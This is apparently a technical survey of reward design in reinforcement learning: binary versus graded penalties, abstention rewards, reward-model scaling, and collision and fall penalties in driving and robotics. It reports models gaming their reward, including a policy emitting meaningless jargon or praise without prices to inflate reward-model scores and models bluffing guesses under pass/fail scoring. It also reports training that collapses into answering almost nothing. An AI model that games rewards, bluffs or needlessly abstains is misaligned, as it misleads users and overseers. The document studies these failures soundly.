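The best-known harm from a pass/fail reward is that it encourages models to guess on factual questions. A model that doesn't know a person's birthday can admit it or invent a date. A wrong date is worse, since someone may rely on it, but both responses score 0. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, for an average score of 0.003, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

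"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score an honest "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains made-up facts. The paper argues that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward bluffing.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. A model that is right with probability p should answer when

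p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2) and 9 for t = 0.9. This is the break-even rule again, with a gain of 1, a safe alternative worth 0 and a loss of t/(1 − t).

The penalty distinguishes errors from abstentions but doesn't account for how serious an error is. If a question about a birthday and a question about a drug dose have the same threshold, a wrong answer to either receives the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They use an explicit threshold instead, which lets a single model do best at every threshold by comparing its confidence with the number in the instructions.

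### Training with three reward values

Later experiments tested this argument about an ideal test-taker by training models. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else with a three-valued reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Under the two-valued reward, abstentions and errors always get the same advantage, and the model's abstention rate quickly fell to nearly zero. Under the three-valued reward, the model kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions. *KARL* (2026) reports the same loss of abstention with rewards of 1 and 0, as expected, since group normalization produces identical advantages from both two-valued schemes.

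The two-valued reward also raised accuracy in the *KARL* experiments, including on kinds of questions absent from training, because it encouraged the model to try questions at the edge of its knowledge. The paper criticizes fixed three-valued rewards for not taking advantage of this. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, they all score 0 and the model stops learning from that question, even if it could have learned the answer.

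The reward for abstaining determines how confident the model should be before it answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats this reward as an adjustable setting, a, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when 2p − 1 > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. This threshold is 50% when a = 0 and 75% when a = 0.5.

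Other designs vary the reward for refusing by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents and first estimates p, the chance of a correct answer, with a model that cannot abstain. The reward for refusing is 1 − p minus a penalty, which is adjusted for each batch to keep the agent from always behaving the same way. The agent therefore gets a larger reward for refusing a hard question than for refusing an easy one.

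Under group normalization, rewarding abstention more on hard questions also weakens the training signal from rare correct answers, as *TIAR* (2026) shows for an abstention reward of 1 − 2p. Suppose a question has p = 1/8 and its group contains one correct answer, three errors and four abstentions. If abstentions score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.89. If they score 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, the group mean rises from −0.25 to +0.125, the spread grows, and the correct answer's advantage falls to +1.00. In an early comparison with the fixed three-valued reward, the 1 − 2p reward lowered accuracy by 0.76% and improved the quality of abstentions by only 0.15%.

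Larger penalties can also stop a model from answering questions it should answer. Suppose a model answers every question and is right 60% of the time. With a penalty of 1, its average score is +0.2, but with a penalty of 9 it is 0.6 − 3.6 = −3. Ideally, the model would then answer only the questions it is at least 90% sure of. Che and colleagues showed that it may learn to answer almost none. As in the two-action choice between the file and the database, the gradient is a × (1 − a) × m, where a is the probability of answering a question and m is the average score for answering it. When m is negative on most questions, a falls, and the factor a × (1 − a) shrinks from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.01 at a = 0.01. The KL penalty's pull toward the original model shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative values toward 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

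This collapse happens only if training on one question affects answers to others, so that losses on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. If every question had its own setting, a weak enough KL penalty would let training settle close to the right threshold. In a test, within ten training steps, the rule made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, but that result comes from a single run. Che and colleagues avoid the collapse by making the model answer every question and state its confidence, and applying the threshold only after training.

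### Pass/fail rewards for agents that use tools

Some safety training for agents with tools uses a two-valued reward, even though these agents can do more damage than a wrong answer can. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones, and ask for confirmation when a harmless request involves a sensitive tool. The reward is the product of several checks, each scored 0 or 1, so failing any check makes it 0. The agent must format its reasoning correctly, end its output properly, and respond in the right way to that type of request. An agent that refuses a malicious request but omits a closing tag therefore gets the same reward as one that carries out the request.

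This reward also sets a lenient standard for doubtful requests. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether a request is harmless or malicious. It earns 1 for carrying out a harmless request or refusing a malicious one, and 0 otherwise. So it scores higher on average by acting whenever it is more than 50% sure that the request is harmless, whether the request is to send an email or to erase a server. If wrongly erasing the server scored −1000 and the other scores stayed the same, the agent would need to be more than 99.9% sure.

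Sha and colleagues report much better resistance to malicious users and tools, with little loss of ability on ordinary tasks. Pass/fail training can therefore make harmful actions less frequent. But the study's tests record whether the agent made a call it should have refused or checked first, and give no extra weight to the most destructive calls.

The tool-calling reward in the GDPO experiments has finer grades than pass/fail, but it doesn't measure harm either. It compares the tool name, parameter names and parameter values with a reference answer. A weather query for the wrong city and a delete command for the wrong folder can lose the same number of points because they contain the same number of errors.

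Neither experiment compares training with and without a separate penalty for destructive or irreversible actions, so they don't show how much such a penalty would reduce severe failures or how much it would lower ordinary performance.

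## Can a reward model tell a bad answer from a catastrophic one?

In the server example, the designers chose a penalty for each outcome. Nobody can choose one for everything a language model might say or do, so a reward model often supplies the score. The reward model's scores reflect severity only to the extent that its training data did.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability. If Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score,

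P(chosen answer wins) = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve from the two-action example. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(Δ), which Lambert derives by looking for the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. The loss pushes the two scores apart with a force of

1 − σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ),

which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice.

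| Score gap Δ | Predicted chance that the chosen answer wins | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

At a score gap of 10, a comparison moves the scores about 11,000 times less than at a gap of 0. That makes sense for ranking answers correctly, because training then concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. But it is a poor way to learn how far below a good answer a catastrophic one should score.

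### What the comparisons leave open

A data set might pair bad answers with good ones and catastrophic answers with good ones, but never a bad answer with a catastrophic one. Judges always prefer the good answer. If the reward model scores good answers 0 and both kinds of failure −10, the total loss on one pair of each kind is 0.00009. Lowering the catastrophic answer's score to −20 cuts the loss to 0.00005, but so does lowering only the bad answer's score to −20. The loss is therefore nearly the same whether the model scores the two failures equally, the catastrophic one lower, or the bad one lower.

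In practice, which answer scores lower may depend on how often each kind appears in the comparisons. The push on a score shrinks exponentially as its gap from the good answer widens, so the gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a learning rate of 1, a separate score for each kind of answer and the good answer fixed at 0, 1000 comparisons bring a score down to about −6.9 and 100,000 bring it down to about −11.5. Bad answers are usually far more common than catastrophic ones, so the bad answer could end up with the lower score. A real network doesn't keep separate scores, and it may well score a destroyed database below a deleted file because of what it learned from ordinary text, but these comparisons don't require it to.

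Comparing a bad answer directly with a catastrophic one can train a reward model to rank them correctly, but not to learn how much worse the second is. The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores measures how consistently judges prefer one answer to the other. If 99 judges out of 100 prefer an untidy log entry to a deleted file, the best-fitting gap is ln(99) ≈ 4.6. If 99 out of 100 prefer the deleted file to a destroyed database, that gap is also 4.6, although the designers' penalties for the three outcomes were 0.01, 10 and 1000. When every judge agrees, no finite gap fits best, so the gap keeps growing until training stops.

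Scores for different prompts are even harder to compare. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change how its answers compare with each other. A botched recipe and a destroyed database could therefore both score −5 on their own prompts, even though destroying the database is far worse.

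### What early harmlessness data recorded

Some early safety data did include comparisons between bad answers and worse ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired workers to provoke harmful replies from language models. At each turn the workers saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. As a result, both responses were often bad, and the conversations became more harmful as they went on. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes using the same method to produce a model that gives lower scores to more harmful responses.

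The data contained the order of severity, but Bai and colleagues discarded most of the information about how much worse one response was than another. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so a reply that lost for being slightly ruder counted the same as one that lost for being far more dangerous.

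Bradley-Terry training fits scores so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. These predictions were very accurate for a model trained only on helpfulness data and slightly underconfident for a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. A one-point gap therefore meant that people would choose the higher-scoring answer roughly 73% of the time, but the gap did not measure how much better that answer was.

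The harmful answers also covered a narrow range. About 42,000 of the harmlessness comparisons came from the project's first model, and only 2,000 came from a later version that picked the best of several drafts. The final round of data, from models trained by reinforcement learning, contained no harmlessness comparisons. The data also came from text conversations, in which no one could take a destructive action such as deleting a database.

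According to Lambert, developers who collect ratings from 1 to 5 still most often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. It used the loss −log σ(Δ − m), where the margin m could be the difference between the two ratings. For ratings of 5 and 2, m is 3, so at a gap of 5 the push to widen it is 0.12 instead of 0.007. The model keeps learning until the gap is well past the margin. Meta removed the term from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Even with the term, a five-point scale limits the margin to 4, and two failures that are both rated 1 get a margin of 0.

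### Why designers bound the score

Designers compress a reward model's scores to limit reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits the reward model's errors. Zheng and colleagues saw this under plain PPO. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a 2-billion-parameter model trained the same way. When asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace, the model produced a stream of grand technical phrases with almost no meaning. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, it praised the Caribbean at length and gave no prices.

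Their remedy, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each answer with a reference answer from the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

reward = σ(score − reference score).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference. It always lies between 0 and 1. The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts. The policy therefore learns quickly at first, then gains less and less from pushing the score higher. Fu and colleagues average over ten reference answers by default, but found that one was enough.

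They trained the same small model with several versions of the reward and tested each resulting model after one pass through about 33,000 examples. The first results column shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, adjusted for length. The second shows its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench |
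|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

A bound alone is not enough, since the clipped reward did as badly as the raw one. This is probably because the clipped reward's range follows the running mean. As the policy finds answers with inflated scores, the mean rises, and so does the ceiling. PAR's ceiling does not move, because its reference answers come from a fixed model.

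The rescaling row is the most relevant to severity. Subtracting a minimum and dividing by a range bounds the reward without giving different scores the same reward, and this method came within four percentage points of PAR. However, a single score of −1000 would push all ordinary answers into a narrow band near the top, and the method's win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while PAR's held up. Still, much of the protection didn't depend on giving the worst outcomes nearly the same reward.

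Fu and colleagues got a similar result when they tested bounding directly. They replaced the score r with min(r, 5), which limits high scores but not low ones, and found that lower limits reduced reward hacking. They also found that the reward model's preferences matched the judge's well up to a predicted win probability of about 0.8, or only 1.4 points above the reference, and less well beyond it. They said they wanted fast learning where rewards are low, because that region is safer to optimize. But the sigmoid is symmetrical, so improving an answer far below the reference raises the reward as little as improving one equally far above it.

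On a second data set of requests for help, the raw score led to reward hacking under PPO in three of the four base models, and PAR avoided it in all three. Two of the three later collapsed under the raw score, and the win rate of the 9-billion-parameter model fell to zero. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, was stable with either reward. PAR mattered less under GRPO. It slowed reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter model, but on Qwen3-4B it finished slightly behind the raw score, with a win rate of about 81% against 84%. This fits the researchers' explanation that bounded rewards help mainly by making the critic's task easier, because GRPO has no critic. All of these measures count how often an answer wins and give no extra weight to a very harmful loss.

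### When the errors have heavy tails

There is also a mathematical case for bounding the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the error. Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting X. Whether the penalty can do this depends on how fast the probability of an error larger than x falls as x grows. The error is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

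Raising the frequency of a set of answers from q to α requires a KL divergence of about α × ln(α/q). The table applies this estimate to two policies that each gain at least about 10 points on average from rare, enormous errors.

| Policy | KL if errors above x have probability 1/x³ | KL if they have probability e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1000 in 1% of answers | 0.16 | 10 |
| Errors above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of answers | 0.0003 | 10 |

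With the heavy tail in the middle column, the policy can keep the same gain while its divergence shrinks toward zero. It is then almost identical to the original model, so its answers are no better, yet its average score can be arbitrarily high. With the exponential tail, which counts as light, the divergence needed for the same gain doesn't shrink. Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general. They also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

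Their measurements suggest that current reward models fall in the safe, light-tailed case. They scored 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 generated answers with open reward models, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring text and found little to exploit. Using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. So the theorem is more a warning about future reward models than an explanation of present failures. Reward hacking still occurs, probably because errors are not independent of true value.

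A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it creates another if the true value is heavy-tailed. They give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses have heavy tails. With a bounded reward, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. A strategy that earns 1 on 999 days and loses 5000 on the next averages −4 a day. If each day's result is passed through a sigmoid, the strategy's average reward is 0.73, compared with 0.5 for holding cash, so training would favor the strategy even though it ruins the client.

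The theorem concerns errors that make scores too high, and a ceiling on scores is enough to block those. The trading agent and the assistant on the server both go wrong because of the floor on scores.

### A curve that flattens only at the top

A reward can distinguish a bad answer from a catastrophic one. Wang and colleagues take the same relative score as PAR, apply the sigmoid, and then take the logarithm.

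| Score relative to the reference | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |
| +5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | −5.007 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | −10.00005 |

Both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid flatten above the reference. Well below it, the sigmoid reduces a five-point difference to less than 0.007, while the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and preserves nearly all of the difference.

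Wang and colleagues derived the formula by asking how to make the trained model behave like the original model restricted to good answers, where "good" means that a judge would prefer the answer to the reference. When training maximizes a reward u with a KL penalty of weight γ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(u/γ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Setting u to the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good therefore produces exactly the behavior they wanted when γ is 1. If the original model was equally likely to give the −5 answer and the −10 answer, the best policy gives the −5 answer 147 times as often as the −10 answer under the log-sigmoid, but only 1.007 times as often under the sigmoid.

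The difference also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose two methods of doing a task both score +1 when they succeed. The first fails 20% of the time and scores −5 when it does, while the second fails 15% of the time and scores −10. The average raw scores are −0.2 and −0.65, so the first method is better. Averaging the log-sigmoid of the scores gives the same ranking, with −1.25 and −1.77. Averaging the sigmoid gives 0.59 and 0.62, which ranks the second method higher because it fails less often, even though its failures are worse.

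Adding up log-sigmoids also stops a high score on one quality from offsetting a very low score on another. An answer that scores +10 for helpfulness and −10 for harmlessness has a raw total of 0, the same as an answer that matches the reference on both. After the transform, the first answer totals −10 and the second −1.39.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference for harmlessness was a plain refusal, and for helpfulness it was a score that only about 15% of the starting model's answers exceeded. The transformed reward beat the raw one at every level of KL divergence, and at equal divergence it left fewer answers with very low scores. But those scores came from the same reward model used in training, so they can't establish that the worst answers became less harmful. The method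 depended on the choice of reference, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 for every prompt made results worse.

The log-sigmoid did less well than PAR in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. Its win rate was 47.6%, far above the raw score's 0.1% but below PAR's 70.8% and slightly below the starting model's 50%. Its MT-Bench score of 4.82 was better than the starting model's. PAR's advantage could come from its floor or from its earlier ceiling, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The log-sigmoid was centered on the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores and PAR on ordinary answers, so PAR's reward began to level off at lower scores.

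Neither curve can add a difference that the reward model never learned. If a bad answer and a catastrophic one both score −10, they will still have equal values after the log-sigmoid is applied.

### Ratings and rubrics with a floor

Many training pipelines have a language model grade each answer on a fixed scale instead of comparing answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, an assistant that deletes a file and one that destroys a database both deserve a 1, the lowest score. The grader can only distinguish them by giving the one that deleted a file a higher score than it deserves.

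Rubrics look more promising because penalties can add up. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. A conversation's score is the total points for the criteria that apply, divided by the maximum number of positive points. *OPD Before RL* (2026) prints some of the criteria for a question about neck pain. An answer earns 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and loses 5 if it doesn't say when worsening symptoms call for professional help.

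Papers disagree on whether HealthBench clips each response's score or only the average. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official procedure, lets individual conversations score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1. *OPD Before RL* also says that scores can be negative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead gives code that clips every response. On balance, the evidence favors clipping the average. To see why the choice matters, suppose a rubric has 20 positive points and two answers each earn 8 of them. One answer also triggers a single −10 criterion and scores −0.1, while the other triggers three and scores −1.1. If each response is clipped, both score 0. Clipping only the average preserves the difference, but its effect on the overall result is small. In a set of 100 conversations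 where the other 99 score 0.6, the result is 0.593 with the first answer and 0.583 with the second.

Other medical rubrics do apply the floor to each response. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the criteria in each area it grades. In three of its five areas, each error deducts half of a criterion's points, and the total cannot fall below 0. With seven criteria, an answer that meets one scores 0 whether it gets two of the others wrong or all six.

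A limit on the deduction for each item can hide severity even when the total score has no floor. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, deducts at most 10 points per item. An answer with one fatal piece of advice can therefore lose no more points than an answer with one error that the rubric's writers consider seriously misleading, and fewer than an answer with two. The limit does little harm in a benchmark when people read the answers alongside the scores, but as a training reward it would train the policy to prefer one fatal error to two misleading ones.

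### A reward model trained on the order of severity

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to teach a reward model about severity. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads a conversation together with a written safety policy and scores the last response's safety from 0 to 1. They designed it partly because ordinary safety classifiers give scores bunched near "safe" or "unsafe", which gives reinforcement learning little signal to learn from.

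Collecting human judgments of severity would have been expensive, so the researchers varied the policy instead. For a category such as violence, a language model listed types of violation, for example images of severed body parts, and sorted them from most to least severe. It then wrote a series of guidelines. The most lenient banned only the worst type, and each stricter one banned more. The researchers kept a pair of guidelines only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter one caught more than 95% of what the more lenient one did. Training then widened the gap between the scores the same response received under the two guidelines, with a margin like Llama 2's.

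The table shows how often several models put a pair in the right order. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |
| With severity pairs, without added policy categories | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| Without either | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 65.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (general model) | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.2% |

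The severity pairs account for nearly all of the improvement, so a reward model can learn much more about severity than it does from ordinary training. But the first two columns measure whether the model reacts correctly to a stricter guideline when the answer stays the same, not whether it can tell a bad answer from a worse one. They also use pairs built the same way as the training data. When the researchers checked 100 of the guideline pairs by hand, 85% had the intended order, so some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the test.

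Only the Safe RLHF column compares two different responses for safety, and the model got about one in four of those comparisons wrong. Accuracy also measures only the order of the scores, so a model could rank every pair correctly and still score a destroyed database just slightly below a deleted file.

A score between 0 and 1 can express the model's confidence that a response breaks the policy, which tracks severity reasonably well near the borderline. Once that confidence is high, the score saturates, and a worse violation can barely change it. The effect on training depends on the algorithm. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the safety score by a helpfulness score and used the product in two ways. Reward distillation takes the product's logarithm, which turns safety scores of 0.0067 and 0.00005 back into −5 and −10. REINFORCE++ uses the product directly, so both responses receive almost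 no reward.

Under reward distillation, policies trained with the new model were about as safe as those trained with Llama 3.1 Instruct as the judge, or safer, in all five settings tested. Under REINFORCE++, they were less safe in all five, though much more helpful. For example, the policy for an Arab book publisher scored 0.77 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness, compared with 0.92 and 3.80 when Llama was the judge. We would expect this pattern from the missing logarithm, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the researchers attribute the lower safety scores to fewer needless refusals.

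## Do systems trained on graded penalties fail less severely?

In theory, an agent trained with the same penalty for every failure has no reason to prefer a mild failure to a severe one. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a system that differ only in the penalty and comparing the failures that remain, but they have almost never done so. The closest experiment involves a simulated car that is about to crash.

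### A car with half a second left

Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained a car to brake and steer just before a likely collision. The car had 0.25 to 1.5 seconds before impact and was travelling at up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians nearby. Porav and Newman assumed that nobody else could get out of the way.

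They trained one policy on each of two rewards. The fixed penalty subtracts 1 for every pedestrian or car occupant involved in a collision. The graded penalty subtracts that person's estimated risk of severe injury or death instead. For a pedestrian hit at v km/h, the estimate is a curve fitted to German accident records:

1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)).

For an occupant, the estimated risk is (Δv/71)⁴, where Δv is the change in the car's speed on impact, in miles per hour. Doubling Δv makes the estimated risk 16 times larger.

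The graded penalty is therefore 0.40 for hitting a pedestrian at 72 km/h and 0.025 for hitting one at 36 km/h. The fixed penalty is 1 at both speeds, so a car that can't avoid the pedestrian doesn't reduce its penalty by slowing down first.

Porav and Newman ran both policies through the same test scenarios, along with a car that only braked in a straight line, and scored all three with the injury formulas. The table gives the average risk of severe injury in percent.

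| Time to impact and speed | Pedestrians: braking only | Pedestrians: fixed penalty | Pedestrians: graded penalty | Occupants: fixed penalty | Occupants: graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 10 m/s | 0.886 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | 5.40 | 2.462 | 1.087 | 0.467 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | 6.08 | 2.860 | 3.487 | 0.579 | 0.663 |
| 0.75 s, 10 m/s | 0.263 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
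| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | 0.360 | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.754 | 0.124 |
| 0.75 s, 30 m/s | 1.650 | 1.799 | 1.633 | 0.495 | 0 |

With a full second or more to impact, both trained policies brought the pedestrians' risk down to zero.

The graded penalty did better in most rows but lost in the hardest one, with half a second left at 30 metres per second. It lost there for pedestrians and occupants alike, so the car wasn't protecting one group at the expense of the other. (The paper's text places the exception at 0.75 seconds, which doesn't match its own table.)

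Part of the reason may be that the injury curve is a sigmoid, so the graded penalty saturates too. Half a second of full braking takes about 18 km/h off the car's speed. Starting from 72 km/h, that cuts a pedestrian's estimated risk from 40% to 12%, but starting from 108 km/h, it cuts the risk only from 94% to 77%. Near the top of the curve, the graded penalty behaves much like the fixed one. That could explain why the graded penalty would do no better at the highest speed, but not why it did worse, which may be luck. Porav and Newman give no error bars and report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with the random seed.

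Averaged over the twelve combinations of time and speed tested, the pedestrians' risk was 1.30% with braking only, 0.62% with the fixed penalty and 0.54% with the graded one. Most of the benefit to pedestrians therefore came from learning to steer, which was possible with either reward. The grading mattered more for occupants, whose average risk was 0.20% under the fixed penalty and 0.07% under the graded one. At 20 metres per second, the policy trained on the fixed penalty left occupants slightly worse off than braking only did.

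These averages include scenarios in which the car hit nobody, so a lower figure can mean gentler collisions or fewer of them. The published tables don't separate the two. The graded policy also had an advantage because it was trained on the same formulas that the researchers used to score it. People who design a reward for a server assistant have no accident statistics to fit such formulas to.

### Braking before an unavoidable crash

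An earlier paper contains the argument behind the graded penalty. Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who might step into the road. Ten times a second, the agent chose between no braking and three strengths of braking. A collision at v metres per second cost

100 + 0.01 × v².

They argued that without the speed term, the agent would not slow down when it could no longer avoid the accident. For each metre per second of speed that the car sheds, their reward function subtracts 0.1 + 0.001 × d² points, where d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres. This deduction discourages braking too early, but if the crash is certain and its penalty is fixed, braking only lowers the agent's total reward.

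But the speed term is small. At the highest starting speed, 16.67 metres per second, it adds 2.8 to a penalty of 100. Shedding one more metre per second before a certain crash saves roughly 0.02 × v points, so (ignoring discounting) braking pays only while

0.02 × v > 0.1 + 0.001 × d².

At 16.67 metres per second, this holds within about 15 metres of the pedestrian, and at 10 metres per second, within 10 metres. Below 5 metres per second, it never holds. A graded penalty can therefore be too shallow to produce the behavior its designers wanted when it competes with other terms in the reward.

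Chae and colleagues did not train a version without the speed term, so this claim is untested. Their car braked fully in the crashes it failed to prevent, but a fixed penalty might have taught it to do the same, since a car usually has to brake before it is clear whether it will stop in time.

Collisions, the severe failures in this case, were also so rare in the agent's stored experience that training never stabilized. The researchers then kept the collisions in a separate "trauma memory" and added ten of them to every batch of 32 ordinary samples, after which the policy became stable within about 2000 episodes.

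Fixed penalties have remained common in driving research. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they give a slow bump the same score as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. It recommends collision speed as a practical stand-in for severity, because actual damage is hard to attribute. Some newer reward functions instead grade collisions by what the car hits. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the penalty is 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a cyclist or running off the road.

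### Fewer crashes or milder ones

A recent braking study lets us separate how often crashes happen from how severe they are. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) simulated a line of three vehicles in which the first makes an emergency stop. The middle vehicle has to avoid the one in front without being hit too hard from behind. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the relative speed at impact, and the researchers measured harm in a similar way, adjusted for the vehicles' masses.

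The experiment compared four strategies in 10,000 random scenarios. In the first, the middle vehicle brakes as hard as it can. In the second, a formula picks the constant braking force with the lowest predicted harm. The other two use policies trained by reinforcement learning, but switch to the formula whenever it predicts less harm. The last column shows the average harm divided by the share of scenarios with a collision.

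| Strategy | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm | Harm per scenario with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking | 93.9% | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Best constant braking | 85.2% | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Learned with SAC, plus fallback | 59.0% | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Learned with PPO, plus fallback | 59.7% | 5.6 | 9.4 |

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is an alternative to PPO that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. The learned strategies improved on the formula mainly by preventing collisions, but the remaining collisions were also somewhat milder.

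A policy can crash less often but cause more harm on average. The researchers also tested a PPO policy without the fallback, after stopping its training too early. It crashed in 74.7% of scenarios, compared with 85.3% for the formula in the same test, but its average harm was 12.2, compared with 9.9 for the formula.

Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to reduce harm when the penalty grows with the harm. They did not train a policy on a fixed penalty, so their results don't show how much such a penalty would have reduced harm.

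### Robots that learn to fall

Falling robots are a purer case, because the policy takes over once a fall is unavoidable and can only limit the damage. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A small network detects falls that the robot can no longer prevent and hands control to a second network, trained with PPO.

The reward subtracts points for contact forces, for loads on the joints and for twisting forces beyond the motors' limits. A force on the head or hands counts 2000 times as much as the same force on the torso. Each training episode has a fixed length, so the robot can't escape the penalties by ending it early.

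The table shows results from more than 5000 simulated falls. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Controller | Peak contact force (newtons) | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying to walk | 4036 ± 2542 | 99% |
| Holds a standing pose | 3132 ± 2383 | 82% |
| Lets the joints go soft | 3138 ± 2575 | 56% |
| SafeFall after the first stage of training | 2768 ± 2113 | 43% |
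| SafeFall after both stages | 1279 ± 1008 | 0.7% |

The standard deviations are large because the falls started from very different postures and speeds. On the real robot, Meng and colleagues measured a peak impulse 22% lower than when the joints went soft, close to the 18% reduction in simulation.

The first-stage row shows results after the robot had practiced with simplified body shapes and falls from random poses near its default stance. The second stage added accurate shapes and realistic falls. Peak force dropped by more than half, although the paper describes no change to the reward, so a graded penalty evidently also needs the right training experience.

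None of the other controllers had learned to fall, so the table doesn't compare a graded penalty with a fixed one. A fixed penalty for falling could not have taught the robot anything, because every episode was a fall and would have received the same score. Meng and colleagues didn't try a fixed penalty for hitting the head, which might have taught the robot to protect its head just as well, though not to land softly on the rest of its body.

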